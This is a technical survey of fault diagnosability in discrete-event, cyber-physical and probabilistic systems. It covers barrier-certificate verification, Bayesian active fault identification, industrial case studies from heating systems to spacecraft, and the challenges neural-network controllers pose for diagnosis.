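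Diagnosability is harder to decide for a single error threshold than for all thresholds together. Lefaucheux shows that a system is AA-diagnosable exactly when it is diagnosable for every tolerated error probability ε > 0. Yet for any one fixed ε, such as 5 per cent, no algorithm can decide for every system whether it is diagnosable. To decide AA-diagnosability, an algorithm only has to check whether evidence keeps accumulating. With a fixed ε, the evidence may stop accumulating, and the answer then depends on the exact value at which the probability settles.

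Haddad's *uniform* version also requires a common bound on the delay, with one N for all faulty runs, including those that have already continued for some time. A faulty system that happens to begin with n letters *a* needs at least n more letters to return to even odds, so the example is not uniformly AA-diagnosable. It does meet the 2005 definition, which measures the delay only from the fault. Uniform AA-diagnosability is undecidable, as proved in the 2016 paper.

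The PSPACE-hardness result in *Verification of AA-Diagnosability in Probabilistic Finite Automata is PSPACE-Hard* (2019) would contradict the 2016 polynomial-time algorithm unless P = PSPACE or the two papers study different versions of the property. The second explanation is plausible because the 2005 definition requires a single delay N for all faulty strings, while the 2016 algorithm lets the delay depend on the run.

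### Outputs that must differ by more than δ

For continuous outputs, a second approach puts a hard limit on the noise instead of a probability. Zhong, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Diagnosability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply it to systems that move in discrete time steps:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), y(k) = h(x(k))

where x is the state, u the input and y the output. A fault occurs when the state first enters a set X_F, and the run counts as faulty from then on even if it leaves the set again.

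The system is *δ-approximate K-diagnosable* if, for every run x that first enters X_F at some step k, and every run x̂ that stays outside X_F up to step k + K,

max over i ≤ k + K of ‖h(xᵢ) − h(x̂ᵢ)‖ > δ

The definition requires the outputs of a faulty run to differ by more than δ from those of every normal run at some point no later than K steps after the fault. It covers all possible inputs, and the faulty and normal runs may have different inputs.

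### Turning diagnosability into a forbidden state

To check this property, Zhong and colleagues pair the system with itself, as a twin plant does, and add a small automaton that counts the steps since the fault. The automaton has K + 3 states: q₀, a counter from q₁ to q_K, a trap and a forbidden state. At each step it reads the pair (x, x̂):

- It stays in q₀ while the outputs are within δ of each other and neither copy is faulty.
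- It moves to q₁ when the first copy enters X_F, if the outputs are still within δ and the second copy is outside X_F.
- It then advances by one at each step for as long as the outputs stay within δ and the second copy stays outside X_F. After q_K comes the forbidden state.
- It falls into the trap, for good, if the outputs differ by more than δ or the second copy enters X_F.

The system is δ-approximate K-diagnosable if and only if the pair and the counter can never reach the forbidden state. Checking this is a *safety* problem, for which many tools exist. The reduction doesn't depend on how the inputs arise, so it also applies when a neural network computes them.

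Zhong and colleagues illustrate it with a system of nine states, numbered 0, 1.2, 2.2, 3.2, 4.2, 5.2, 6.2, 7.2 and 9. The output is the state itself, every run starts at 0, and state 1.2 is faulty. With δ = 1, a faulty run and a normal run compare as follows:

| Step | Faulty run | Normal run | Difference | Counter for K = 2 | Counter for K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | q₀ | q₀ |
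| 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1 | q₁ | q₁ |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1 | q₂ | q₂ |
| 3 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 1 | forbidden | q₃ |
| 4 | 7.2 | 9 | 1.8 | forbidden | trap |

For K = 2, the outputs are still within 1 of each other at the deadline, so the system is not diagnosable. After one more step they differ by more than 1, so the system is diagnosable for K = 3.

### Barrier certificates

A program can search all the pairs of a nine-state system, but a system with continuous states has infinitely many. A *barrier certificate* proves that a system cannot reach a set of states without listing the states it can reach. Here it is a function B of the two copies' states and the counter, with three properties:

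1. B ≤ 0 at every possible starting point.
2. B > 0 wherever the counter is in the forbidden state.
3. B never increases from one step to the next, whatever the inputs, until the counter falls into the trap.

If B starts at or below zero, it can never rise above zero, so the run can never reach the forbidden state. The certificate is *hybrid* because it has a separate formula for each state of the counter.

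For a finite system, it is easy to write down a valid certificate by setting B to 1 at every combination from which the forbidden state is reachable and to −1 everywhere else. With continuous states, nobody knows in advance which combinations these are, so Zhong and colleagues choose a form for B, such as quadratic polynomials with unknown coefficients, and search in two ways for coefficients that satisfy the three conditions.

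*Counterexample-guided synthesis* starts from a finite sample of states and inputs. At each sampled point, the conditions are linear in the unknown coefficients, so a linear program can find coefficients that satisfy them across the whole sample. A solver then searches for any other point where the resulting function violates a condition. If it finds one, the procedure adds that point to the sample and repeats both steps. If it finds none, the function is a certificate. If the linear program has no solution, no certificate of the chosen form exists, but one with more terms might.

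*Sum-of-squares programming* requires f and h to be polynomials. It relies on the fact that a sum of squares can't be negative. For example, 2x² + 2x + 1 is never negative because it equals x² + (x + 1)². To ensure that B is at most zero wherever a polynomial g is at least zero, it is enough to find a multiplier λ, itself a sum of squares, such that −B − λg is a sum of squares. Wherever g ≥ 0, λg is also at least zero, so −B is too. Semidefinite programming, a standard kind of optimisation, can search for B and λ together.

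Failure to find a certificate doesn't show that a system is undiagnosable. To prove that it is, Zhong and colleagues define a second kind of function, whose value some choice of inputs can keep lowering until the system enters the forbidden state. A concrete pair of matching runs, like the pair in the table, is a simpler proof when one can be found.

### Certificates compared with grids

The older way to check such a system is to divide the continuous states and inputs into a grid and analyse the resulting finite model, as Pola, De Santis and Di Benedetto did in 2017. Zhong and colleagues object that the number of cells grows very quickly with the number of variables. They report no running times, but a rough count for their case study supports the point. The study has two room temperatures between 15 and 30 °C, so a grid with a spacing of 0.1 °C has 22,500 cells. Pairing the system with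 itself and adding the counter for K = 5 gives about four billion combinations, or about 90 trillion with a third room.

A quadratic certificate for two rooms has 15 coefficients for each of the counter's eight states, or 120 in all. For three rooms it has 224.

These numbers measure the size of the certificate but not the computation needed to find it. The solver that looks for counterexamples still has to search a high-dimensional continuous space, and a harder system may need polynomials of higher degree, which have many more coefficients.

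### The diagnoser and the limit on noise

Once a system passes the test, the diagnoser works by elimination, as in the discrete case. After each reading y(k), it computes the set of normal states that could explain the record so far:

M(k) = ( {f(x, u) : x ∈ M(k−1), u ∈ U} ∩ {x : ‖h(x) − y(k)‖ ≤ δ} ) \ X_F

where U is the set of allowed inputs. If M(k) becomes empty, no normal run fits and the diagnoser reports a fault. In the nine-state example, the faulty run might produce the readings 0, 2.2, 3.2, 5.2 and 7.2, the second of them wrong by 1. The sets are then {0}, {2.2}, {4.2}, {6.2} and ∅, and the alarm comes at step 4, exactly at the deadline.

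Zhong and colleagues state that this diagnoser meets the deadline as long as each reading is within δ of the true output, but this does not follow from their definition. In the same example, if the last reading is 8.2 instead of 7.2, it is within 1 of both the faulty run's true output and the normal run's output, 9. The normal run could then have produced all five readings, so no diagnoser could justifiably raise an alarm at step 4. Measurement error can move the reading from either run towards the other run's output, so the error can be at most half of δ, as in Deng and colleagues' margin for timing errors. An engineer whose sensor is accurate to within 0.5 therefore has to check the system with δ = 1.

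Computing M(k) exactly is often impossible for continuous states. Zhong and colleagues suggest using a slightly smaller set, which ensures that the diagnoser misses no fault. However, the diagnoser may raise a false alarm, because the smaller set can become empty while a normal explanation still exists.

### Two heated rooms

In the case study, each room loses heat to the outside air at 10 °C, exchanges heat with the other room and has a heater whose power the input sets between 0 and 1. Both temperatures start between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, and a fault occurs when both are between 24 and 26 °C. The sensors measure both temperatures, and δ is 0.5. Zhong and colleagues report that both methods found quadratic certificates showing that the system is diagnosable for K = 5 but not for K = 3. In their simulation with both heaters at half power, the diagnoser raises the alarm one step after the fault.

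The result for K = 5 cannot be right. Suppose both rooms start at 20 °C and both heaters run at full power for one step, which brings the rooms to 23.75 °C. In one run, the heaters then raise both rooms to exactly 24 °C, which is a fault, and hold them there at about 21 per cent power. In the other run, they keep both rooms at 23.75 °C with slightly less power, and no fault occurs. The outputs of the two runs are never more than 0.36 apart, so the system is not diagnosable with δ = 0.5 for any K. By the theorem on barrier certificates, no valid certificate for K = 5 can exist, so the reported functions must violate one of the conditions.

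The simulation did not reveal the problem because the temperature in its run rises through the middle of the fault region, where every temperature close to the reading is faulty. The problem arises whenever a fault is defined as a measured quantity crossing a threshold and the system can stay close to that threshold on either side. It could be avoided by a definition that ignores normal runs very close to the threshold, or if faults changed how the system behaves afterwards. The reduction is sound, but an engineer should check a computed certificate exactly, and test it against runs near the threshold, before relying on it.

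### Inputs that cannot separate two faults

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so a hard limit on the noise does not suit it. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) instead measures how far apart different fault models are relative to the noise, and this measure depends on the inputs.

Their method starts with a finite list of models, one for each known fault and possibly one for the healthy system. For each model m, a filter such as the extended Kalman filter predicts the next measurement ŷ_m and the covariance S_m of its prediction error. After each measurement, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the models that predicted it well. If h* is the true model, the diagnosability over a window of N steps is

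λ = min over m ≠ h* of the average of E[ (ŷ_h* − ŷ_m)ᵀ S_m⁻¹ (ŷ_h* − ŷ_m) ]

with the worst window deciding the value for the whole run. If λ is zero, some wrong model can make the same predictions as the true one throughout a window.

Their example has two actuators, each of which moves one coordinate of the state. In the first model both work normally:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + noise

In the second model, the second actuator has half its strength. If the controller never uses that actuator, so that every input has the form (u₁, 0), the two models always make identical predictions and λ = 0. Any nonzero command u₂ to the second actuator makes the predictions differ. If the two filters start from the same estimate, their first predictions differ by u₂/2. With a prediction variance of 1, a command of 2 gives a squared distance of 1, and a command of 4 gives a squared distance of 4.

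Kong and colleagues prove that the probability of the true model tends to 1 if that model is on the list, the filters are accurate and stable, and λ grows without limit as the window gets longer. The last condition is very demanding, because λ is an average per step and usually stays bounded when a machine's inputs are limited. It also seems stronger than necessary, because the expected evidence against each wrong model still grows in proportion to the number of measurements if the average separation stays above some fixed positive number.

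Because the true fault may not be on the list, the algorithm rejects any model whose prediction errors are statistically too large or too small. If it rejects every model, it resets the probabilities to equal values and continues. It identifies a fault when one model's probability passes a threshold, 95 per cent in the experiments, and reports an unknown fault if no probability does before the run ends.

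### Choosing inputs that separate them

The active version of the algorithm also chooses the next input. It maximises the geometric mean of the distances between all pairs of models, because maximising λ directly would require knowing the true fault. Suppose one input gives three pairs the distances 10, 10 and 0, and another gives 2, 2 and 2. The first input has the higher arithmetic mean but leaves one pair inseparable. Its geometric mean is zero, so the algorithm picks the second. Kong and colleagues prove that this choice keeps λ above zero as long as the allowed inputs do not all give the same geometric mean.

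Simulations of both versions used 500 random trials for each setting. The first system had two connected water tanks and three possible leaks: from the first tank, from the second, or between them. In one trial out of five, the true fault was not on the list. As the window grew, the failure rate fell to nearly zero with chosen inputs, but more slowly with ordinary inputs. The delays were similar.

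In the same experiment, the failure rate without the reset levelled off at up to 4 per cent, which is the 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting the true model multiplied by the 80 per cent of trials in which that model was on the list. With neither the reset nor the rejection test, the rate settled at 20 per cent, because the algorithm always diagnosed a listed fault in the other 20 per cent of trials, where the real fault was not on the list.

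The second system was a satellite orbiting Mars that had lost some of its torque about one of three axes. Its normal controller only tracks the desired attitude, and with that controller's inputs the algorithm failed in more than 45 per cent of trials, even with long windows. Chosen inputs reduced failures rapidly and shortened the delay. In one trial, the algorithm could not distinguish a weak first axis from a healthy satellite using the normal inputs, but it identified the fault using the chosen ones, which left the satellite's attitude almost unchanged. Halving the available torque made identification less reliable, but random errors of 10 per cent in the fault models, together with disturbance torques of up to 10 per cent of the maximum control torque, had little effect.

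## Has the theory worked on real equipment?

Engineers have applied the theory to heating systems, a photocopier, telecommunication networks and spacecraft. Most of this work analysed models of the equipment and exposed poorly chosen sensors, unclear documents and mistakes in the models. There is much less evidence about how many faults a diagnoser misses or how many false alarms it raises on a machine in service.

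### Two heating systems

Heating and ventilation equipment is a natural application. It has few sensors, its parts are hard to reach, and one operator may have to trace alarms from a whole group of buildings. Sampath and colleagues analysed two versions of a system with a fan, a pump, a boiler, a valve and a controller:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that can fail | valve, controller | valve, pump |
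| Sensors | water flow | water flow, pump pressure |
| States in the model | 104 | 130 |
| States in the diagnoser | 158 | 245 |
| I-diagnosable | yes | no |

When there is demand for heat, a working controller opens the valve, starts the pump and turns on the boiler. When demand ends, it closes the valve, stops the pump and turns off the boiler. In the first system, the controller can also fail on, so that it always calls for heat, or fail off, so that it issues none of these commands.

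One flow sensor is enough to find two faults in this system. If the controller commands the valve to open when there is no demand, the controller must have failed on. If the pump then starts and no water flows, the valve must also be stuck closed.

The positive result holds only for I-diagnosability, under which detection is not required until a command has tested the faulty part. A controller that has failed in the on state never tells the valve to close, so a stuck-open valve can never be told apart from a working one. Under the original definition, the first system is not diagnosable either.

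In the second system, the valve's state can't be determined once the pump has failed off, because no water flows whether the valve is open or shut. If the valve jams shut while the pump is running, the flow stops but the pressure remains, which proves the jam. A later loss of pressure proves that the pump has failed too. But if the pump fails first, the sensors show no pressure and no flow from then on, whether or not the valve still works.

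Sampath and colleagues made the system I-diagnosable without adding a third sensor. They replaced the flow sensor with one that reports the position of the valve stem, which should move at every command whether or not the pump is working. Before installing anything, an engineer can learn from the model that this replacement will work.

The team computed these results with UMDES, a software library it was developing at the University of Michigan, and combined the component models with a separate program, MEC. According to Lafortune and colleagues, the group was still maintaining UMDES in 2018. The UMDES commands are also available in DESUMA, a tool the group developed with Laurie Ricker of Mount Allison University in Canada. During an internship at Johnson Controls, Sampath also built a diagnostic engine for a newer type of ventilation unit and described the results in an internal report.

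### A photocopier's paper feeder

Sampath later joined Xerox and applied the method to the paper feeder of a digital copier. The main aim was to diagnose faults in machines with few sensors (Sampath, 2001, *A hybrid approach to failure diagnosis of industrial systems*). The feeder has only two sensors, one that detects the arrival of a sheet and one that checks the height of the paper stack. If no sheet arrives, a motor may have stalled, a solenoid may have broken, a feed roll may be damaged, or the tray may be empty.

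The solution was to add *virtual sensors*, programs that extract more information from signals the machine already produces. A Xerox patent by Sampath, Godambe and colleagues, *Systems and methods for a hybrid diagnostic approach of real time diagnosis*, describes two kinds for the feeder. One consists of simple counters, which track the number of sheets fed and the stack-height readings over successive feeds. The other analyses the ground return current, which combines the current drawn by all the feeder's components. It works in four steps:

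1. Engineers run the feeder in its normal condition and with each known fault. They record the peak current and the strength of the signal at different frequencies.
2. They fit a statistical classifier that represents each condition as a cluster of these measurements.
3. During a print job, the program takes the same measurements and chooses the nearest cluster.
4. Another program converts the result into an event and places it in sequence with the commands and the readings of the real sensors.

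The diagnoser then treats the classifier's result like any other observable event. It can therefore use evidence of gradual damage, such as a degraded solenoid, without requiring the event model to describe electrical currents.

It also weakens the guarantee. The diagnoser treats every event it receives as correct, but the current varies between feeds and the classifier can choose the wrong cluster. Because the classifier always chooses the nearest cluster, it will also label a fault missing from the training runs as one of the conditions in those runs. The patent describes how to build the system but does not report how often its diagnoses were right.

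### Alarms in telecommunication networks

A single fault in a telecommunication network can set off many alarms, because each piece of equipment provides services to others. The operator has to work out which fault caused them. Rozé and Cordier adapted the diagnoser to this problem in *Diagnosing Discrete-Event Systems* (2002). They converted a model of the network, including its faults, into a finite automaton that analyses alarms as they arrive.

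Networks are harder to diagnose than heating systems because a single diagnoser needs a model of the whole, larger system, and alarms from distant equipment may arrive out of order. The method in *Diagnosis of Asynchronous Discrete Event Systems, a Net Unfolding Approach* therefore uses no global state or global clock. It orders two events only if they occur at the same site or one causes the other. Ten events with no such connections could occur in 3,628,800 different orders, but the method can represent them as a single history.

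The French researchers planned fairly realistic tests. ERCIM's *MAGDA*, which describes one of their projects, proposes connecting a real network manager to a simulator of a simple network, with fault scenarios based on alarm logs from a real network. This would test whether the method can handle realistic sequences of alarms, but not whether the model matches a working network.

### Checking spacecraft models

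NASA's Livingstone program diagnosed faults by comparing a spacecraft's readings with a model of its components. *Practical Formal Verification of Diagnosability of Large Models via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cavada and Pecheur, 2003) used a twin plant to test Livingstone's model of the propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental space plane. The model had roughly a thousand constraints.

Whether the check was possible depended on the software. Two tools used *binary decision diagrams*, a compact way to store large sets of states, and each needed more than 1.5 gigabytes of memory just to build the twin plant. A third method converted the problem into a logical formula for a satisfiability solver. Building the formula took one second and 17 megabytes, or two seconds and 28 megabytes for a larger version of the model.

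At first, every fault that Cavada and Pecheur tested appeared undiagnosable, because the model allowed several parts to fail at once in ways far outside normal operation. When they allowed only one fault in the faulty copy and none in the healthy copy, the check proved that the sensors could reveal when one valve was stuck closed and when another was stuck open. If the switch that reports the second valve's position could also fail, that valve's fault was no longer diagnosable.

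These checks were stricter than ordinary diagnosability in that they allowed no delay. A fault failed the test if the two copies could differ on the valve's condition at any moment, even if later readings would have resolved the difference.

In the most interesting result, the check found a run in which a valve that releases excess pressure from the liquid-oxygen tank was stuck open, but all the readings matched those of a closed valve. A fault like that could empty the tank unnoticed. Cavada and Pecheur spent a couple of hours going through the run with one of the engineers who had built the model. They found that it depended on the tank being unpressurised, in which case pressure rates fell below thresholds that the model did not handle properly. The engineer confirmed that the model lacked a constraint but said that the situation would not arise in real operation. Once Cavada and Pecheur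 required the tank to be pressurised, the fault was diagnosable.

*Enabling FDIR design through diagnosability and recoverability analysis* (Bittner, 2016) reports three case studies on the attitude and orbit control of the European Space Agency's Solar Orbiter, which was still being designed at the time. The studies used *timed failure propagation graphs*, which show how the effects of a fault spread and how long each step can take. A model checker can test whether such a graph covers everything the system model allows.

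In one study, the first version of the graph was incomplete, and some delays were longer than the manual analysis had estimated. The tool took 30 minutes to prove that the corrected graph was complete. Another study examined software that processes gyroscope readings and has 13 possible input faults. Generating the graph took 4 seconds, and finding the tightest time limits took 43 minutes.

Bittner submitted five issues to the mission's design review, four of them major. The review panel resolved them by confirming or explaining how the design worked, improving the documentation, and recognising unusual cases that the existing fault response handled correctly. The analysis therefore clarified the design but did not reveal any fault that the spacecraft would have mishandled. It covered how faults spread but not whether they could be diagnosed. Bittner tested the twin-plant check separately,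 on benchmark models that did not include Solar Orbiter.

Two other projects used models of the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter. Bittner reports that Thales Alenia Space used one to evaluate a method for generating a diagnoser from a failure propagation graph. COMPASS, a set of tools for designing spacecraft, includes a method that generates both fault detection and recovery. Its developers demonstrated the method on a model of part of the orbiter.

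### How much the model matters

The heating, X-34 and Solar Orbiter studies all worked with models, so they could not measure missed faults or false alarms in service. Researchers have tested related methods for hybrid systems on hardware, including a Xerox printer and an electrical power testbed, but those experiments tested particular diagnosers, not the guarantee that every modelled fault is detectable. The failure rates in the 2025 satellite study described earlier come from simulations. In 2013, Zaytoon and Lafortune listed proofs of concept in manufacturing, transport, batch processing and computer security, and wrote that applying the theory to real systems still required substantial work.

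A proof of diagnosability covers only what is in the model, so a single omission can invalidate it. For example, if the small valve has a flow sensor and the model leaves out clogged pipes, the diagnoser will respond to a clog by reporting with certainty that the valve has jammed, and a repair crew may replace a working valve.

Omitting a transition from the model can be as harmful as omitting a fault. If the real controller sometimes cancels an opening before any water flows, a healthy valve also produces *open, close*, and the diagnoser raises a false alarm. Adding the transition prevents the false alarm but makes the jam undiagnosable, because a healthy valve could have its opening cancelled in every cycle.

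An engineer can avoid listing faults by modelling only healthy behaviour and treating anything else as a fault. This can catch faults that nobody anticipated, but Zaytoon and Lafortune point out that such a model may be unable to identify the fault and gives no guarantee that a particular fault is detectable. One such method for manufacturing builds its model from recorded behaviour and can produce a high rate of false alarms.

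Defenders of the theory answer that the models need not be very detailed or built from scratch each time. Sampath and colleagues acknowledge that modelling a component takes knowledge of the equipment and judgement about how much detail to include. But once engineers have a library of component models, software can combine them into a system model and build the diagnoser. The two heating systems, for example, use the same models of the fan, valve, boiler and heating demand. Their diagnosers have fewer than twice as many states as the system models, far below the exponential worst case. Sampath and colleagues say that the worst case may be rare in practice, but they describe their own experience as limited.

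Sinnamohideen's original argument, that coarse models are enough for abrupt faults, is plausible for the heating systems. A stuck valve or a stopped pump changes what happens next, and the diagnoser can detect that without the exact water temperature. The argument is weaker for the photocopier and the X-34. Xerox had to analyse a continuous current to detect a worn solenoid. On the X-34, the fault was abrupt (a valve stuck open), but the model's thresholds for tank pressure did not cover every case. Even for an abrupt fault, a coarse model is reliable only if it divides the continuous measurements in the right places.

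## Which assumptions does a neural-network controller break?

The controllers in the examples so far follow rules that an engineer wrote, such as opening the valve before starting the pump. A neural-network controller instead computes each command from the latest measurements, using a formula whose coefficients come from training. For a measurement y and a command u, a typical network with L layers computes

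z₀ = y

z_ℓ = φ(W_ℓ z_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ) for ℓ = 1, …, L − 1

u = W_L z_{L−1} + b_L

The matrices W_ℓ contain the *weights*, the vectors b_ℓ are the *biases*, and φ is a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate values z_ℓ are the network's *activations*. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the commands imitate an expert's or score well in simulation. Both then normally stay fixed, so the same measurements always produce the same command.

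A car that brakes for a stationary obstacle makes a convenient example. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, describe it by its distance d from the obstacle and its speed v, which change every 0.05 seconds:

d(k+1) = d(k) − 0.05 v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 u(k))

One network estimates the distance from a camera image. A second network turns that estimate and the measured speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1.

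Diagnosability theory assumes a known model, a list of faults, a known set of observations and unchanging behaviour. A neural controller affects each of these assumptions differently.

### The model is known but no longer small

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can compute exactly what it will do, even though engineers often call such networks black boxes. Replacing u with the network's formula gives an ordinary discrete-time system, so the definition of δ-approximate K-diagnosability applies unchanged. The definition does not depend on explaining why the network brakes at a particular moment, which may be hard.

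The difficulty is the size of the model. The small valve's controller alternates between two commands, whereas the car's second network has hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off across a straight line in the plane of distances and speeds, and 400 lines can cut a plane into up to 80,201 pieces. The network follows a different formula in each piece, and the second layer divides the pieces further. A hybrid automaton with one mode per piece would be far larger than the thermostat's. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) acknowledges that verification tools do not yet handle the networks and nonlinear motion of real autonomous systems.

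Deciding whether a closed loop with a neural-network controller settles to its target is NP-hard in general, even if the network has a single neuron, according to proofs cited in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025).

An engineer can also search for failures by simulation. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested an engine's fuel control, a wind turbine and a steam condenser, each with a conventional controller and a learned one. They used a standard tool to search for inputs that would make the systems violate any of eight requirements. The tool found violations of seven with the conventional controllers and five with the learned ones, although a table in the paper gives eight and six. For the condenser, the average search took 0.2 seconds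 with the conventional controller and 74 seconds with learned ones. Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that learned controllers need new testing methods, which may be right, but the results would look similar if the learned controllers simply violated their requirements less often.

### A camera needs a model too

The car's equations predict its motion, but the first network takes an image as input, and no equation gives the image for a particular distance and speed. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a learned image generator and analyse the resulting loop.

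Researchers disagree about how much the generated images should vary. Earlier generators took random numbers as an extra input. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that these numbers have no physical meaning, so an analysis has to allow for many images that the camera would never produce. Their generator makes one image for each state. Akinwande and colleagues reply in the braking study that one image per state leaves out changes in the surroundings. Their generator takes extra inputs for physical conditions, such as lighting, each with a stated range.

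For diagnosability, leaving out variation is the more serious mistake. If the model has one image per state, a faulty run and a normal run may look different in the model but identical on a real road, where the light also changes. A finding that the model is diagnosable would then not carry over to the real car. Akinwande and colleagues let the conditions change freely at every step. This is unrealistic but safer, because it can only add spurious matches between runs.

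Geng and colleagues also train their generator to be most accurate in the parts of the image that affect the controller's commands. That makes sense for predicting the car's motion, but a diagnoser that examines the images might need the other parts.

With colour images, Akinwande and colleagues divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They proved that the car stops in time from 4,677 cells, found failures in 3,498 and left the rest unsettled. The proofs concern safety, not diagnosability, and they apply to images from a generator trained on simulated driving scenes. No proof relates these images to those from a real camera.

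### Faults when nothing has broken

A neural network that misjudges the distance and brakes too late may be computing exactly the function it learned in training. In that case no component has failed, so the list of failure events does not include the mistake.

The usual solution is to define the fault by a condition on the system. Zhong and colleagues let the set of faulty states be a physically unsafe region or a region where the system has violated its task. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) defines diagnosability for any such condition and shows that the Michigan group's definition is a special case. For finite models, *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) converts fault events into a division between normal and faulty states, so a fault defined as an event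 can also be defined by a condition on the state.

The engineer still has to choose the condition. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so the car needs v²/15.86 metres to stop, or about 25 metres from 20 metres per second. At least three definitions of a fault are reasonable:

- The car hits the obstacle. This is clear, but detecting it is no use.
- The car enters a state with v² > 15.86 d, from which even full braking cannot prevent a collision.
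- The network breaks a rule, such as "brake fully whenever the obstacle is closer than 1.2 times the stopping distance".

The condition v² > 15.86 d does not identify the cause of a failure. With greyscale images, Akinwande and colleagues found failures in 3,464 of the 10,000 cells. By the stopping formula, no controller could have stopped a car starting in about nine-tenths of these cells, so those failures should not be attributed to the network.

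The braking rule separates the network's mistakes from hopeless situations, but it also creates a sharp threshold, so the fault can be undiagnosable for the same reason as in the two heated rooms.

### What a log of the network adds

A program can record a neural network's inputs, outputs and every activation in between, which makes the network easier to observe than most mechanical parts. But the extra signals are less informative than their number suggests.

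Suppose the car logs its speed, its braking command and the network's distance estimate. In one run the obstacle is 40 metres away and the network estimates this correctly. In another it is 30 metres away and the network overestimates the distance by 10 metres throughout. The estimates, speeds and commands are the same in both runs. If the car stops 5 metres short of the obstacle in the first run, it hits the obstacle in the second, and the two logs are identical until the impact. Like the control-panel light at Three Mile Island, the estimate is not an independent measurement of the quantity that matters, in this case the actual distance. A radar would provide an independent measurement.

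Logging the activations does not remove this limit. In a working network without random inputs, every activation is a function of the measurements, so a complete record of the measurements already contains the same information. Activations can still be useful to log in place of images that take up too much space to store, and they may present the information in a form that a simple program can use. They can also reveal faults in the computer itself, because an engineer can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the log.

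### Proofs for a network that changes

A proof of diagnosability covers one set of weights, so after retraining the engineer has to check the new loop from the beginning, even if the new network scores better on every test. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend versioning a component's specification as its model, training data and operating conditions change. The same practice would suit diagnosability proofs, each of which should be labelled with the weights it covers.

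Some controllers change their weights while they run. Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, designed one for a spacecraft that turns by speeding up or slowing down four reaction wheels. The fault is a partial loss of a wheel's torque. A conventional controller steers the healthy spacecraft, and a six-layer network adds a correction. The method has three steps:

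1. Train the network on many simulated faults and disturbances.
2. Make small random changes to one layer at a time, and measure their average effect on the tracking error under faults that were not in the training data. The fourth layer proved the best one to adapt.
3. During flight, change only that layer's weights W, by the rule Ẇ = Γδzᵀ − γW.

In this rule, z is the layer's input and δ is the tracking error traced back through the later layers. Γ sets the speed of learning, and γ pulls the weights towards zero. In the simulation, one wheel lost half its torque for 15 seconds and another lost three-quarters for 30 seconds. Adapting the fourth layer gave a smaller tracking error than adapting the first layer, the fifth layer or no layer.

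Taheri and colleagues prove that the tracking error stays within a bound, but this does not guarantee that faults can be diagnosed. The controller can compensate for a weak wheel without anyone learning that the wheel is weak, and good compensation may even remove evidence of the fault.

Because the adaptation follows a known rule, the definition of diagnosability can still apply to this loop. The engineer must either treat the changing weights as part of the system's state, which adds 225 variables for the fourth layer, or prove diagnosability for every set of weights the network might reach. The theorem does not give a definite region of weights to check. It bounds how far the weights can stray from certain ideal values, but nobody knows those values or the largest possible disturbance in advance. Its proof also assumes that an error term stays below a constant, although that term grows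 with the weights' distance from the ideal values.

### Plant faults, computing faults and wrong decisions

A system with a neural controller can go wrong in three places, which the table compares using the braking car. The last column covers a simple check in which an engineer runs a clean copy of the network on the logged image and speed and compares its command with the logged command.

| Fault | Example | What changes | Does the check reveal it? |
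|---|---|---|---|
| in the plant | worn brakes | how the car responds to commands | no |
| in the network's hardware or software | a memory error alters a weight | which command the network computes | yes, if the command is different |
| wrong decision by an intact network | the network misjudges the distance in fog | nothing | no |

Recent research addresses all three, but mostly to keep systems working, catch most failures or explain them afterwards, rather than to prove that every fault is detectable.

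In the spacecraft study, Taheri and colleagues also tested how much diagnosing plant faults helps, by giving the conventional controller an estimate of each wheel's loss. When the estimate was 40 per cent and the true loss was 50 per cent, tracking improved. When the estimate was 45 per cent and the true loss was 75 per cent, tracking got worse. Both estimates appear to meet the paper's condition for a tighter bound on the error. The bound limits the worst case, so tightening it does not guarantee a smaller error in a particular run. Detecting that a wheel has weakened is therefore not enough for this controller, because a poor estimate of the loss can make tracking worse.

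Computing faults are often flipped bits. In a common 8-bit format, the number 5 is 00000101. Flipping the last bit changes it to 4, but flipping the first changes it to −123. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, injected random bit errors into an agent that plays the game Minecraft. The agent uses a language model to plan subtasks and a smaller network to control each movement. Both networks worked well with up to one wrong bit in ten million. At higher rates, up to one in a thousand, the controller tolerated errors much better than the planner. Their remedy includes a circuit that detects and clears abnormally large values. Smaller errors get through, but many do no harm. An error that never changes a command is not diagnosable from the commands, but an engineer may reasonably decide not to count it as a fault.

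*CREATE* deals with calculation errors and assumes that the stored weights are correct. *NAPER* (2025) protects the stored weights by running several models together, and it can recover from any number of flipped bits if they affect only one model in each layer. It explicitly excludes errors in the program code. *SANAI* (2026) embeds check bits in the weights to protect them from deliberate attacks.

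Most work on detecting wrong decisions concerns robots whose networks turn images and instructions into movements. Sentinel, a monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), compares the robot's planned actions from one moment to the next to detect erratic behaviour. A robot can also fail while moving smoothly, so a second model uses video to assess whether the task is progressing. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) estimates progress directly from the network's activations and needs only successful demonstrations for training. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the robot's commanded actions, because activations mix the appearance of the scene with the robot's behaviour and are unavailable for closed models.

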